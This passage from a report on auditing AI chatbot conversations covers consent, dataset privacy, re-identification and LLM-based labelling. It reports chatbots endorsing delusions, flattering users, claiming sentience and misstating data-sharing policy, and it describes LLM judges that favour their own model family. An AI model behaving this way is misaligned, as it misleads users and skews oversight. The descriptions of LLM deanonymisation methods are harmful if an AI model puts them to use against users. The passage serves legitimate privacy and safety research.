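| Conversations not anonymous | −1.4 | +1.1 (not significant) |

The recipient, purpose, location and type of conversation made no detectable difference to participants' ratings. Participants did not rate university researchers measurably better than an insurance company, or research on AI's risks to society measurably better than personalised advertising. These results don't support the expectation that people will trust researchers because their work serves the public.

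The safeguards helped only a little. With all of them in place, the estimated appropriateness was still about 41 when a hospital used the conversations to improve people's experience with AI. Tran and colleagues conclude that informed consent matters, but in their results telling people made the difference, and asking for their consent added almost nothing. This may be because the scenario said that someone had asked for consent, not that the user had given it. Participants may also have stopped noticing details after reading many similar paragraphs. The sample had a larger share of men, Democrats and graduates than the US population, and the scenarios were hypothetical.

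### Using public conversations without asking

Researchers who find a conversation online often have no way to ask its author for consent. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate roleplay on Character.AI, follows research practices developed for social media data, where getting everyone's consent isn't feasible. Asking could also weaken the evidence, because people with embarrassing or alarming conversations might be the most likely to refuse, and an audit could then miss the failures it was meant to find. Defenders add that the author has already made the page available to strangers, that a study publishing only totals exposes nobody further, and that the public gains a check on products whose makers hold nearly all the records.

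Critics reply that people don't expect everyone to read a page just because anyone could open it. The theory of contextual integrity, which Tran and colleagues used to design their survey, holds that sharing information is appropriate when it follows the norms of the setting. If a woman sends her sister a link to a chat about a lump in her breast, a stranger who copies the chat into a dataset may be violating the norms under which she shared it. Collection also makes the chat easier to find. Before, a stranger needed the exact address or a lucky search, but someone with the dataset can search a hundred thousand conversations at once. Even *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025), which collected about three million public characters, accepts that some of their greetings contain sensitive material that the writers might not want singled out.

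Contextual integrity suggests that the recipient and the purpose should matter, but survey participants' ratings of appropriateness hardly changed with either. Their ratings fell most when nobody had informed the user, which is the normal situation for someone whose share link ends up in a corpus.

Much of this disagreement is about republishing conversations, not counting what happens in them. An auditor can read shared pages and publish a rate without exposing anyone much further, but releasing the text exposes every author again. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* quotes only chatbot characters marked "Public" and leaves "Unlisted" ones out of its shared dataset, although people can open both without an account. The same rule would let an auditor quote a conversation that someone posted on Reddit as a complaint, but not one known only from an archived link. The rule is sensible for chats too,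 since they are often more personal than characters made for others to use.

### People who cannot consent for themselves

The man in the Post's example could agree to share his own words, but he couldn't agree for his ex-wife or children. Donated chats have the same problem, because even careful donors hand over details about friends, colleagues and relatives. The GDPR generally requires researchers to inform people whose data they obtain from someone else, but it exempts research where this would take disproportionate effort. Tracing everyone mentioned in thousands of chats would surely qualify. The protection of people mentioned in the chats then depends mostly on researchers removing names and other details.

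Children pose a different problem. WildChat required no account, so its team could not reliably know visitors' ages, and a share page seldom reveals its author's age. Where an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's permission for children under 16, though countries can lower the age to 13. In Texas, digital services need a parent's permission to share or sell a child's identifying information, according to the Texas Attorney General. This permission may be hard to get without revealing what the child wrote, and Oregon's attorney general, quoted in *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026), says children tell chatbots things they haven't told their parents. A study that leaves children out avoids this problem but can't show how assistants treat them.

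When a user has died, relatives may have the logs and a strong reason to share them. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that at least seven families have sued Character.AI, blaming its chatbot for a relative's suicide or mental harm. The GDPR still protects living people named in the logs, but it does not protect the data of the dead, although individual countries may. A family's permission is a good reason to examine how an assistant behaved before a death, but a weaker reason to publish the whole history, which may contain things the person kept from them.

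### Withdrawing after release

A team that holds the only copy of a donated history can delete it on request, but nobody can delete every copy of a dataset once it is public. ShareLM's consent text says that users can have all their conversations removed at any time, but that someone has very likely already saved an older version.

A WildChat user who wants their conversations removed may struggle to prove which ones are theirs, because they had no account. Even if the maintainers delete the conversations, copies may remain in the ShareLM collection, which includes WildChat, and in the fiction dataset that Gupta and colleagues released. Zhao and colleagues also trained a language model on early WildChat conversations, and deleting the text would not undo its influence on that model.

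The GDPR's right to erasure doesn't fully solve this. An organisation that must erase data it has published also has to take reasonable steps to notify others using that data. But the right has an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair, and withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses unlawful. Researchers can keep withdrawal effective for longer by controlling who receives the data, as sharetrawl's maintainers do by approving each request.

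### Browser extensions that sell chats

Users of ShareLM, a research browser extension, installed it to have their chats copied and can see when it is recording. Some free commercial extensions that offer ad blocking or a private connection may also copy every question and answer, according to SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages*, which summarises a report in The Register. The AI expert Lee Dryburgh said these chats end up in a searchable database whose owners sell access. The database replaces users' identities with codes but keeps the full conversations, including names and birth dates.

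Dryburgh ran 205 searches on one commercial platform and retrieved about 490 different prompts on sensitive subjects, from at least 435 users. Some came from health workers who had pasted in real patients' data. Those patients took no part in the conversations or in the decision to install the add-on.

### The sale of Character.AI's chat histories

The sale of Character.AI in bankruptcy could transfer far more conversations than any donation study has collected. Its parent company, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 (court notice, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). State attorneys general objected to the plan to sell the platform with its users' private chats. The plan involved more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private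 Chats*, 2026).

The company's privacy policy allows it to transfer personal information if the company is sold. The US Trustee's office, which oversees bankruptcies for the Justice Department, called the policy "ambiguous" in a court filing that Smalley describes. The company had updated the policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer. The filing also quotes the chatbot's answer to whether it would share a conversation: "Not without your explicit permission." A user who relied on that answer would have had a false idea of what could happen to their chats, because a chatbot's reply does not set company policy.

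US bankruptcy law lets a judge approve a sale of personal data that a company's privacy policy forbids, if the judge first appoints a privacy ombudsman and nobody has shown that the sale would break another law. Gotberg (2025) explained in Senate testimony that such sales set customers, who want the company to keep its promises, against creditors, who want to be paid, and that the law gives both groups' claims equal priority. The judge in this case ordered that an ombudsman be appointed, at the states' urging.

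The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, signed a contract on 16 November that required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract did not commit the buyer to privacy rules after the sale. The buyer then won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.ai denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says the chat histories will move so that people can keep using their accounts, and that accounts of users under 18 are excluded. The court has scheduled hearings on the sale for 7 and 8 December.

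Some users will want to keep their characters and chat histories. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before the company sells their data. That would let those users keep their chats without deciding for everyone else. The people who donated Character.AI chats to Zhang and colleagues could choose whether to share them.

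## Can shared conversations be made safe to release?

Researchers who publish conversations usually remove names, email addresses and phone numbers first, but this does not make a chat history anonymous. People also mention employers, places and events, and they have recognisable ways of writing. A long history links all of these details to one person.

Suppose a woman donates her ChatGPT history and researchers remove her name. In March she asked for help rewriting the night rota at her town's hospital, which employs 600 nurses. In June she asked how to practise a viola part for the town orchestra's summer concert, and in September she asked how to help her twins through their first week at school. None of this is secret, but in July she also asked about leaving her husband. If one in a hundred of the nurses plays in the orchestra, one in a hundred has twins starting school, and the two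 facts are unrelated, then the expected number of nurses with both is 600 ÷ 10,000, or 0.06. She is almost certainly the only one, so a colleague who read the transcripts could identify her without any software and learn that she had asked about leaving her husband.

The colleague could combine the three conversations only because they were linked. Auditors can use linked histories to see gradual changes, but these histories are also the hardest to anonymize.

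### What automatic removal left in WildChat

WildChat's makers had already run Presidio, a Microsoft tool for removing identifying details, before they released the corpus. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) examined what remained in 5,000 English conversations, taking no more than one from each scrambled IP address so that heavy users could not dominate the sample. They searched the text with a different Microsoft detector, from the commercial Azure service, and dropped the categories in which it made too many mistakes. They then used GPT-4 to label each conversation's task and any sensitive topics. They checked 20 conversations for each topic label, discarded one label that was right less than 70% of the time, and found the others right 87% of the time on average. These checks don't show how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed.

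More than 70% of users' queries still contained something the detector classed as identifying. People's names appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code. The 70% figure overstates the danger because it includes organisations and the names in stories, many of them probably fictional. But the team also found a real passport number, real people's email addresses, and access tokens for online services. Presidio had often missed details in unusual formats.

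Other conversations were sensitive without containing any identifier. GPT-4 labelled 6.3% as sexual or erotic, 4.1% as about healthcare, 3.3% as about personal relationships and 2.0% as about emotions or mental health. One person asked how much cannabis to put in a drink, and the detector flagged nothing. The paper reports that almost 15% of conversations involved sensitive topics that such detectors don't cover. That figure must use a narrower definition than the full list of topics, since academic matters alone account for 29.9%. People may have chosen WildChat for requests they didn't want on their own ChatGPT accounts, so these rates may not hold for other sources.

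### How ShareGPT was withdrawn

ShareGPT, the browser extension for publishing ChatGPT conversations, once let anyone download them in bulk through its API. In *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied a copy of about 50,000 conversations. Presidio flagged roughly 30,000 of them, and the researchers read 200 of those, oversampling the heavily flagged ones. They confirmed identifying details in 106. In the other 94, Presidio had flagged only false positives, such as celebrities' names or made-up phone numbers.

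One user pasted in emails complaining about their living conditions, which included the names, addresses and phone numbers of the user and the staff member handling the complaint. Another, apparently a primary school teacher, asked for a lesson plan and gave the grade they taught, their school and its district.

Tran and colleagues write that social security numbers and other identifying details led to ShareGPT's withdrawal. But in a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the developer says the function for reading conversations was disabled "due to excess traffic". In a later copy there, the developer says only that API access has ended and that nobody has actively maintained the project since 2024. Both reasons could be true, since bulk copying creates traffic as well as a privacy problem.

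According to the *Dataset Card for ShareGPT52K90K*, anyone who logs in and accepts the dataset's conditions can still download the conversations scraped before the API closed.

### Identifying people with language models

Working out who wrote an anonymous record used to take expertise and many hours, but language models that can search the web now do much of this work. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) selected 30 privacy-relevant conversations from 1,916 ChatGPT sessions, masked the names, email addresses and file paths, and gave the masked conversations to a Gemini model with web access. The model correctly named one person by combining an affiliation, a research topic, a rough location and the timing of events. The researchers could confirm the answer because the logs came from their own group of at most 12 people. They say that so few cases can't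 establish how often this would happen.

Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) tried to identify the people in 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, which Anthropic had published without names. They matched 43 interviews (3.4%) to a person, but had no list of true identities to check against. They therefore generated 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit. The best models named the right person in 47% to 48% of these. Most people have published less about themselves, so that rate does not apply to ordinary users.

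Wen and Li then tested several protections on 143 of the synthetic interviews, all ones where at least one model had already identified the person. The table shows how often twelve model set-ups still named the right person.

| Protection | Average of the twelve | Best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original removal of names | 75.1% | 97.2% |
| Presidio masks names, places and similar details | 62.0% | 85.3% |
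| Masking, then paraphrasing | 45.9% | 65.7% |
| A specially trained model removes identifying passages | 35.1% | 55.9% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% | 56.6% |

Masking did little to protect people's identities because ordinary phrases, such as a job description next to a project and a period of time, still identified them. Adding false details worked best on average, but some models disregarded the contradictions as transcription errors. The method also required a list of true facts about each person, which someone preparing donated chats would seldom have.

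Failed attempts to identify a user can also hurt people. When a model's search results included the right person but the model failed to pick them, it named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. That person could then be blamed for a stranger's conversation.

Someone can also connect a conversation to its author's other conversations without searching the web. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, matched anonymous chats to earlier ones by comparing the users' messages. They correctly linked at least one conversation for up to about 10% of WildChat users and for 50% to 75% of a group of about 30 programmers. The programmers may have been easier to link because they kept returning to the same projects. The matching was set to wrongly match no more than 10% of people who were not in the earlier records, which would still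 produce many false matches in a large corpus. An employer, or anyone else who already holds some of a donor's chats under the donor's name, could find the rest in a public corpus.

Anonymized text can still reveal traits the writer never stated. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, studied ChatGPT histories from 1,057 donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which people described themselves, then used an open model to infer each person's country, gender and age group. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. The paper is inconsistent about whether the team also removed place names, so some may have remained and made the country easier to guess. Many guesses followed stereotypes. The model misclassified about half of the women as men, often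 because they had asked technical questions, and it placed nobody over 45 in the right age group.

### Redaction and what it costs

Automatic redaction usually combines fixed patterns, which catch details such as phone numbers, with a model that recognises names and places. For ShareChat, Yan and colleagues ran both in several languages, then checked the results with a language model and by hand. Such checks are necessary because detectors disagree. Presidio flagged more than half of the ShareGPT conversations that Zhang, Yao and colleagues studied. In *Semantically-Aware LLM Agent to Enhance Privacy in Conversational AI Services* (2025), Amazon's detector flagged only 3,461 samples from a ShareGPT dataset of 70,000 conversations, and some of those were false alarms. The studies may have counted different units, but a low count is weak evidence that a corpus contains little personal information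 unless the detector's misses are also measured.

Removing identifying details from a conversation also removes facts an auditor needs to judge the reply. If software replaces a town with a placeholder, the auditor can't check whether the assistant gave the right polling place. If it removes a public figure's name, the auditor can't check whether the assistant invented an accusation. Placeholders that stay the same throughout, such as "Person 1", at least preserve who did what. False details read more naturally than placeholders but can make a correct answer look wrong. For example, sound advice about a dose for a 70-year-old patient may look like a mistake if the software changes the patient's age to 30.

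Redaction can also run on the donor's own device, as it did for the donors Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited in the same four countries. The researchers then never hold the original text, so a break-in at their university can't expose it. But nobody can later check what the software removed or run a better program on the original. The trained model Wen and Li tested is small enough to run on a powerful home computer, but not on most phones.

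Donors who redact their chats by hand can spot identifying details that a program might miss. Zhang, Yao and colleagues let the people they interviewed remove whatever they wished from their chats beforehand. The nurse in the invented example might recognise that the viola identifies her. But she might also delete an exchange because it embarrasses her, and the auditor would not know whether it had contained a bad reply.

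### Paraphrasing what people wrote

If researchers quote a message word for word from a public corpus as an example, a reader can search for the sentence and find the whole conversation. Zhang, Yao and colleagues therefore quoted nothing verbatim from ShareGPT, while Mireshghallah and colleagues printed messages with altered names and details.

A short paraphrase reveals much less than a full transcript, but paraphrasing a whole transcript does little to protect its author, as the table above shows. Pham and colleagues likewise found that rewriting users' messages barely changed how many authors they could link.

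Paraphrasing a conversation removes its wording, which is often the evidence an audit needs. "You clearly know your own body" is flattery, but "the assistant expressed confidence in the user's judgment" could describe flattery or ordinary politeness. Researchers can keep more of the evidence by quoting the assistant and paraphrasing only the user. They still have to check the quotations for private details, since assistants often repeat what users have told them.

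### Access under a licence: DelusionEval

Researchers can also keep more of the text and limit who reads it. DelusionEval, a dataset from the team that studied logs of delusional conversations, contains 725 excerpts reviewed, filtered and anonymised by hand. Each has one of 18 labels for an assistant's behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or expressing romantic interest.

Stanford University's *DelusionEval Data Use Agreement* (2026) allows applicants to use the data only for non-commercial scientific research. Everyone with access must have training in protecting research participants, and nobody may pass the data on. Researchers must not try to identify or contact anyone in the excerpts, or combine the excerpts with other information in a way that makes identification more likely. The agreement also bans using the data for diagnosis, advertising, insurance, hiring or police profiling,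 or to build systems that reinforce delusions. Researchers must promptly report leaks and any risk of re-identification they discover, and must not publish excerpts that materially increase that risk. Stanford can end access immediately after a breach, and the researcher must then destroy local copies unless the law or a formal institutional policy requires keeping them.

Under these terms, a qualified outsider can still read what the assistant wrote and dispute a label, which published totals would not allow. A journalist, or a company that wants to improve a commercial product, may not qualify. The ban on combining sources could also stop an auditor from matching an excerpt to a lawsuit to learn what happened afterwards. The release contains excerpts, with no listed field for the date, model version or participant, so an auditor can't follow one person's whole history or tell which assistant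 was at fault.

Unlike the DelusionEval agreement, the shorter terms in *Request access to sharetrawl* require data users to delete any conversation that the maintainers say has been removed. They also forbid inferring sensitive personal data about the people in the conversations. This protects those people from the kind of profiling that Zaman and Garimella demonstrated, but it could prevent an audit of whether an assistant gives worse answers to people of a particular religion.

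A licence deters misuse and gives the owner grounds to act, but it can't prevent someone who has downloaded the data from breaking the terms. A secure system like the National Internet Observatory's offers more protection because the data never leave it. Zaman and Garimella recommend combining such systems with binding agreements and repeated tests of what a model can infer from the redacted text.

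### Queries that return only totals

In the most restrictive arrangement, nobody outside the organisation holding the data reads any conversations. An auditor submits a question, software runs it over the text, and the auditor receives only totals. Anthropic's Clio system applies a related idea inside a company. Tran and colleagues describe a system in which AI assistants examine the conversations and people see the patterns.

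Totals can expose someone too. If one query finds that 12 nurses in a town discussed divorce, and another finds that 11 of them don't play in the orchestra, the difference reveals that one nurse who does play in it discussed divorce. Query systems therefore need to withhold small counts, limit overlapping queries or add random noise to the answers.

These safeguards make rare failures harder to audit. If a system hides every count below 20, an assistant could encourage 19 people to harm themselves and the auditor would not see it. Auditors also have to define a behaviour before they can count it, so they are unlikely to discover one that nobody expected. And they can't tell whether the software labelled the conversations correctly unless someone they trust can read a sample.

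### When the personal passage is the evidence

Some redaction removes the information an auditor needs. In the invented exchange about blood-pressure tablets, a program that deleted all health information would leave the assistant saying that a short break is usually harmless, but not what the man had stopped taking. The recommended version of WildChat has the same problem on a larger scale because it leaves out whole conversations flagged as toxic.

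The conflict is sharpest when an assistant draws out private information. Zhang, Yao and colleagues describe a user who asked ChatGPT to act as a therapist and disclosed increasingly specific details as it gave advice. An auditor would want to know whether ChatGPT's questions were reasonable. If placeholders replaced the details, the auditor could see that the user had disclosed something, but not whether the assistant had needed to know it.

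Personal details are too common for researchers to drop every message that contains them. In the donated histories that Zaman and Garimella examined, 34.5% of users' messages contained personal information, so removing those messages would leave many replies without the question they answer. It may also remove more from the end of longer conversations, since *Chatbot Confessions*, a study of shared conversations, found that 60% of private disclosures in longer conversations come in the last quarter. Auditors would also look there for an assistant that had stopped pointing a distressed user towards help, as GPT-4o tended to do in tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

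Researchers can avoid part of the problem by labelling behaviour before they redact the text. If they also label a sample of the redacted text, they can report how much redaction changed the measured rate. Readers would then know whether redaction had hidden failures, but someone independent would still need to check the original labels. DelusionEval's card doesn't give the number of excerpts the reviewers filtered out or the behaviours in them, so its users can't tell whether the worst replies were removed.

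## How is behaviour measured across hundreds of thousands of messages?

The logs that Moore and colleagues collected from people harmed by chatbots contain 391,562 messages. Reading each for ten seconds would take more than six months of full-time work, and the team wanted to look for 28 behaviours. With this much text, auditors usually read a sample, write down exactly what they want to count, and have a language model look for it in every message. People then label some of the same messages so the auditors can see how often the model is wrong.

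### Writing the codebook

Auditors first have to decide which messages belong to a conversation. A ChatGPT export stores each conversation as a tree, with a new branch each time the user edits a message or asks for a different reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch per conversation, choosing the current one where the file identified it. This makes the transcript readable but can leave out a bad reply that the user rejected by asking for another.

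A codebook lists the behaviours to label, with a written rule, or code, for each. Five of the researchers read samples of the logs and drafted 53 codes with guidance from a psychiatrist on the team. They labelled some messages by hand, had a model label the same messages, and studied the disagreements. After three rounds, they had 28 codes, each with a description and up to 12 examples of messages that do or don't fit.

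The examples settle cases that a short description leaves open. One code applies when an assistant claims a unique connection with the user. "I'm the only one who gets you" counts, but "You're my everything" does not, because it doesn't compare the assistant with anyone else. Another team might draw the line elsewhere and get a different percentage from the same messages.

### Having a model apply it

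An LLM annotator is a language model that labels messages according to a codebook. Moore and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash. For each code, they gave the model the code's definition, the message and the three messages before it. The model had to explain its decision, quote the words that supported it, and score the match from 0 to 10. The team counted a score of 7 or more as a yes for most codes, but required at least 9 for those about harm and a few others. A higher cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more real cases, so the choice of cut-off changes the final percentage.

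A model can also label the same text differently from one run to the next. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company where several of them work. They had a model check 10,000 conversations four times for possible signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. It flagged 576 conversations at least once, but 318 of those in only one or two of the four runs. A single run would not show this variation.

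Moore and colleagues checked Gemini's labels on a sample of 560 messages. For each code, they took ten messages that Gemini had flagged and ten chosen at random. Three researchers labelled each message without seeing Gemini's answer, and Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time.

### What kappa adds

Two labellers who know nothing about the messages will still agree on some of them by luck. Kappa measures how much better than luck they did:

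kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the Stanford check, Gemini labelled 53% of the messages "yes" and the human majority labelled 34% "yes". If the two sets of labels had been unrelated, both would have been "yes" for about 18% of messages and "no" for about 31%, so they would have matched on 49% by chance. They matched on 77.9%, which gives a kappa of .566.

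This version, for two labellers, is called Cohen's kappa. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two, and it was .613 among the researchers. Gemini therefore agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with each other, though a majority vote is usually easier to match than one person's opinion. The researchers had also written the codebook, so outsiders might agree less.

The overall figures conceal large differences between codes:

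| Behaviour | Gemini's flags in the check | Flags the human majority confirmed | Agreement among people (Fleiss' kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User expresses isolation | 10 | 9 | .93 |
| Assistant claims or implies it is sentient | 14 | 13 | .79 |
| Assistant facilitates violence | 10 | 3 | .88 |
| Assistant misrepresents its abilities | 14 | 5 | .38 |
| Assistant ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 13 | 4 | .17 |

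People agreed about which messages facilitated violence, so most of Gemini's flags for that code were mistakes, which a better model or prompt might fix. People barely agreed about which messages fit the grand significance code, and a better model wouldn't help much with it because the definition doesn't make clear which messages should count.

When a model's label differs from the only human labeller's, an auditor can't tell whether the model is wrong or a second person would have agreed with it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) has this limitation. It used Claude models to label real conversations and compared their labels with one person's on 50 conversations.

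Kappa can be low when a behaviour is rare, even if coders agree on most turns. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) studied 17,930 turns between people and a career-reflection chatbot. Two people labelled 100 of the chatbot's turns for whether it had challenged the user. They agreed on 93, yet their kappa was .34. Challenges were so rare that two people answering no almost every time would have agreed on about 89 turns by chance. The paper also reports a kappa adjusted for rarity, which was .86. The adjusted figure shows that the coders seldom disagreed, but the sample contained too few challenges to show whether they could reliably recognise one.

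Nepal and colleagues then tested models only on turns where both people had agreed. This gives a clean answer key but leaves out the hardest cases, so models probably score higher on it than they would on the whole corpus.

Some studies check a model's labels only against another model's. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used Claude Opus 4.6 to label failures in 100,000 WildChat conversations and GPT-5.4 to check its labels on a sample of 10,000. Kappa was .62 when both models read the transcripts, and .84 when both read a short report of signals that models had already tagged, such as a user expressing frustration. The shared report may have made the labels more consistent without making them more accurate, because a mistake in it could cause errors in both models' labels. Potts and Sudhof relied on models because a person might need extensive research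 to judge a single conversation about, say, complex code. That is a fair reason not to hand-label everything, but experts could still have checked a small sample.

### Why rare behaviours need human checking

For a percentage, it matters more whether a model finds too much or too little, and kappa doesn't show this. In the 280 messages that Moore and colleagues drew at random, Gemini's label was yes 49 times and the human majority's was yes 25 times, but both were yes in only 19 cases. With all codes pooled, Gemini's rate would therefore have been about twice the human rate.

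False alarms matter most when a behaviour is rare, because nearly every message lacks it and could be wrongly flagged. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), who work on content safety at Pinterest, give an example in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*: if one item in a thousand breaks a rule, and the model wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong.

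Two of the Stanford researchers therefore read every user message that Gemini had flagged as expressing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts (85%) but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts (62%). The review couldn't find messages that Gemini had missed, so both totals may be too low.

The team did not give the assistant's replies the same complete review. Its figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence rely on Gemini's labels. In the check, most of the human reviewers agreed with Gemini on only three of the ten replies it had flagged as encouraging violence. Gemini's flags may be more accurate for replies to openly violent messages, but the check was too small to tell.

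To find missed cases, people have to read messages the model did not flag. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians review 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the model's labels. The clinicians found signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five others. But six cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the model misses one, and its true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 54%.

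### Correcting the percentage

If auditors know how often the annotator errs in each direction, they can correct its percentage. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other messages that it correctly leaves alone. The observed rate combines real cases with false alarms:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

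true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. Suppose a model flags 3% of messages, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%. The true rate is (0.03 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 1.3%. In 10,000 messages there would be about 128 real cases, of which the model would catch about 103. The other 197 of its 300 flags, about two thirds, would be wrong.

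With these error rates, the annotator's raw percentage is too high when the true rate is below about 9% and too low when it is above.

The correction can be large. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) adjusted its estimates from 2,977 British police incident logs for labelling errors. The estimated share of logs with signs of homelessness fell from 9.7% to 2.9%, and the share with signs of mental ill health fell from 29.4% to 22.9%.

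For a rare behaviour, a small change in the specificity estimate can greatly change the result. In the example above, a specificity of 97.5% instead of 98% would halve the estimated true rate to about 0.6%, and 97% would reduce it to zero. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from the human-labelled sample. In one of their examples, about 200 human labels give an interval ten percentage points wide, which would be useless for a behaviour found in 1% of messages. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

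Auditors also have to choose the human-labelled messages carefully. In the full Stanford check, Gemini caught 96% of the cases people identified, but it caught only 76% of those among the randomly drawn messages. Half of the messages in the full check were ones Gemini had already flagged, where it could hardly miss anything. An auditor who put 96% into the formula would correct too little for missed cases. The error rates must also describe the same unit as the observed rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of automated checks on transaction agents, warns against combining an error rate for whole patterns of failure with a count of single turns.

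No formula can resolve disagreements over how a text should be labelled. *AraCrypto-ML* (2026) used the correction to estimate how many Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency were educational. The estimate was 19.5% using the labels its two annotators had agreed on, 12.7% using only one annotator's labels, and 24.0% using only the other's.

### Role-play and earlier messages

A user who writes "I am the chosen one" may be expressing a delusion or playing a game. Moore and colleagues told Gemini not to count fiction, jokes or hypotheticals as delusional, and revised these instructions many times. Gemini still made some errors. It flagged one reply as facilitating violence, apparently in part because the reply mentioned blowing up "fake worlds for fun".

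How role-play should be coded also depends on the behaviour being measured. The Stanford codebook counts role-play between the user and the assistant as romantic interest, but it counts sexual role-play as delusional only if someone explicitly endorses a delusion, such as the belief that the assistant is sentient. People can also move from role-play to delusion without any single message showing the change. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

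Auditors who reuse the codebook on other conversations should measure annotation errors again. WildChat, for example, contains so much fiction that an annotator could make far more of these errors there than in the Stanford logs.

An annotator that sees only three earlier messages will miss a game that the user set up fifty messages ago. The Stanford researchers saw the same three messages when they checked Gemini's labels, so they could have made the same mistake and counted it as agreement. Missing context can also hide danger. One Ash user invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and levels of risk. When the user wrote only in the code, the product's risk filter didn't respond. OpenAI likewise describes signs of risk that are spread across several messages or hidden in ordinary conversation.

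Auditors can give the annotator the whole conversation, but some conversations run to thousands of messages, and the annotator might then label a message based on something that happened in an earlier one. As a compromise, auditors can have short passages labelled first, then have people read the full conversation around passages flagged as serious.

### Percentages of messages, conversations or people

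If an assistant gives one bad reply in every conversation of 25 replies, 4% of its replies are bad but 100% of its conversations contain one. Both figures are correct, so a company or a critic could choose whichever suits them. The heise news report *ChatGPT* gives OpenAI's own figures for signs of problems such as psychosis or mania as about 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages.

A "percentage of messages" can mean different things. Moore and colleagues report that chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. They calculated a percentage for each of the 19 participants and averaged the results, so someone with 125 messages counted as much as someone with 121,415. This stops the heaviest users from dominating the figure, but it doesn't give the share of all messages.

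The figure for romantic interest varies widely with how it is calculated. Averaged over participants, chatbots expressed it in 9.1% of their messages. Gemini labelled 45,086 chatbot messages as expressing romantic interest, which would be about 23% of the chatbots' messages if they wrote half of the corpus. Fourteen of the 19 participants (74%) received at least five such messages.

### Models that label their own family's output

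A model used as an annotator may judge its own replies, or those of related models, more leniently. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked the same answer. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the models seem to favour a familiar kind of answer rather than a particular model's name. Across 7,489 decisions in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, models were modestly less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from their own model family.

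Models don't always favour their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and LLaMA models slightly favoured theirs, by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen model was 2.8 points harsher on its own. In most of these comparisons, models judge which answer is better or acceptable, a looser question than whether a message contains a specific behaviour. But a detailed codebook may not remove this bias, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence of family preference even when models follow written scoring criteria.

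The Stanford team largely avoided this risk because it used Gemini to label conversations that were mostly with GPT-4o. Nepal and colleagues used a GPT model to label most behaviours of a GPT-4o chatbot, but they also had a Claude model label the entire corpus. On the ten codes they compared, kappa between the two models ranged from .70 to .89 in the larger of the two studies they analysed. Family preference is therefore unlikely to explain their main results, though both models could make the same errors. Auditors who compare assistants from different companies need human-labelled replies from each assistant. Otherwise, an annotator that misses more of one assistant's failures would make that assistant look safer.

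## What can be inferred from people who chose to share?

People who share their conversations differ from people who don't, so an auditor can label every message correctly and still publish a misleading percentage. This error is called selection bias. Researchers can't calculate its size from the collected conversations alone, because it depends on the conversations they don't have.

### How conversations drop out

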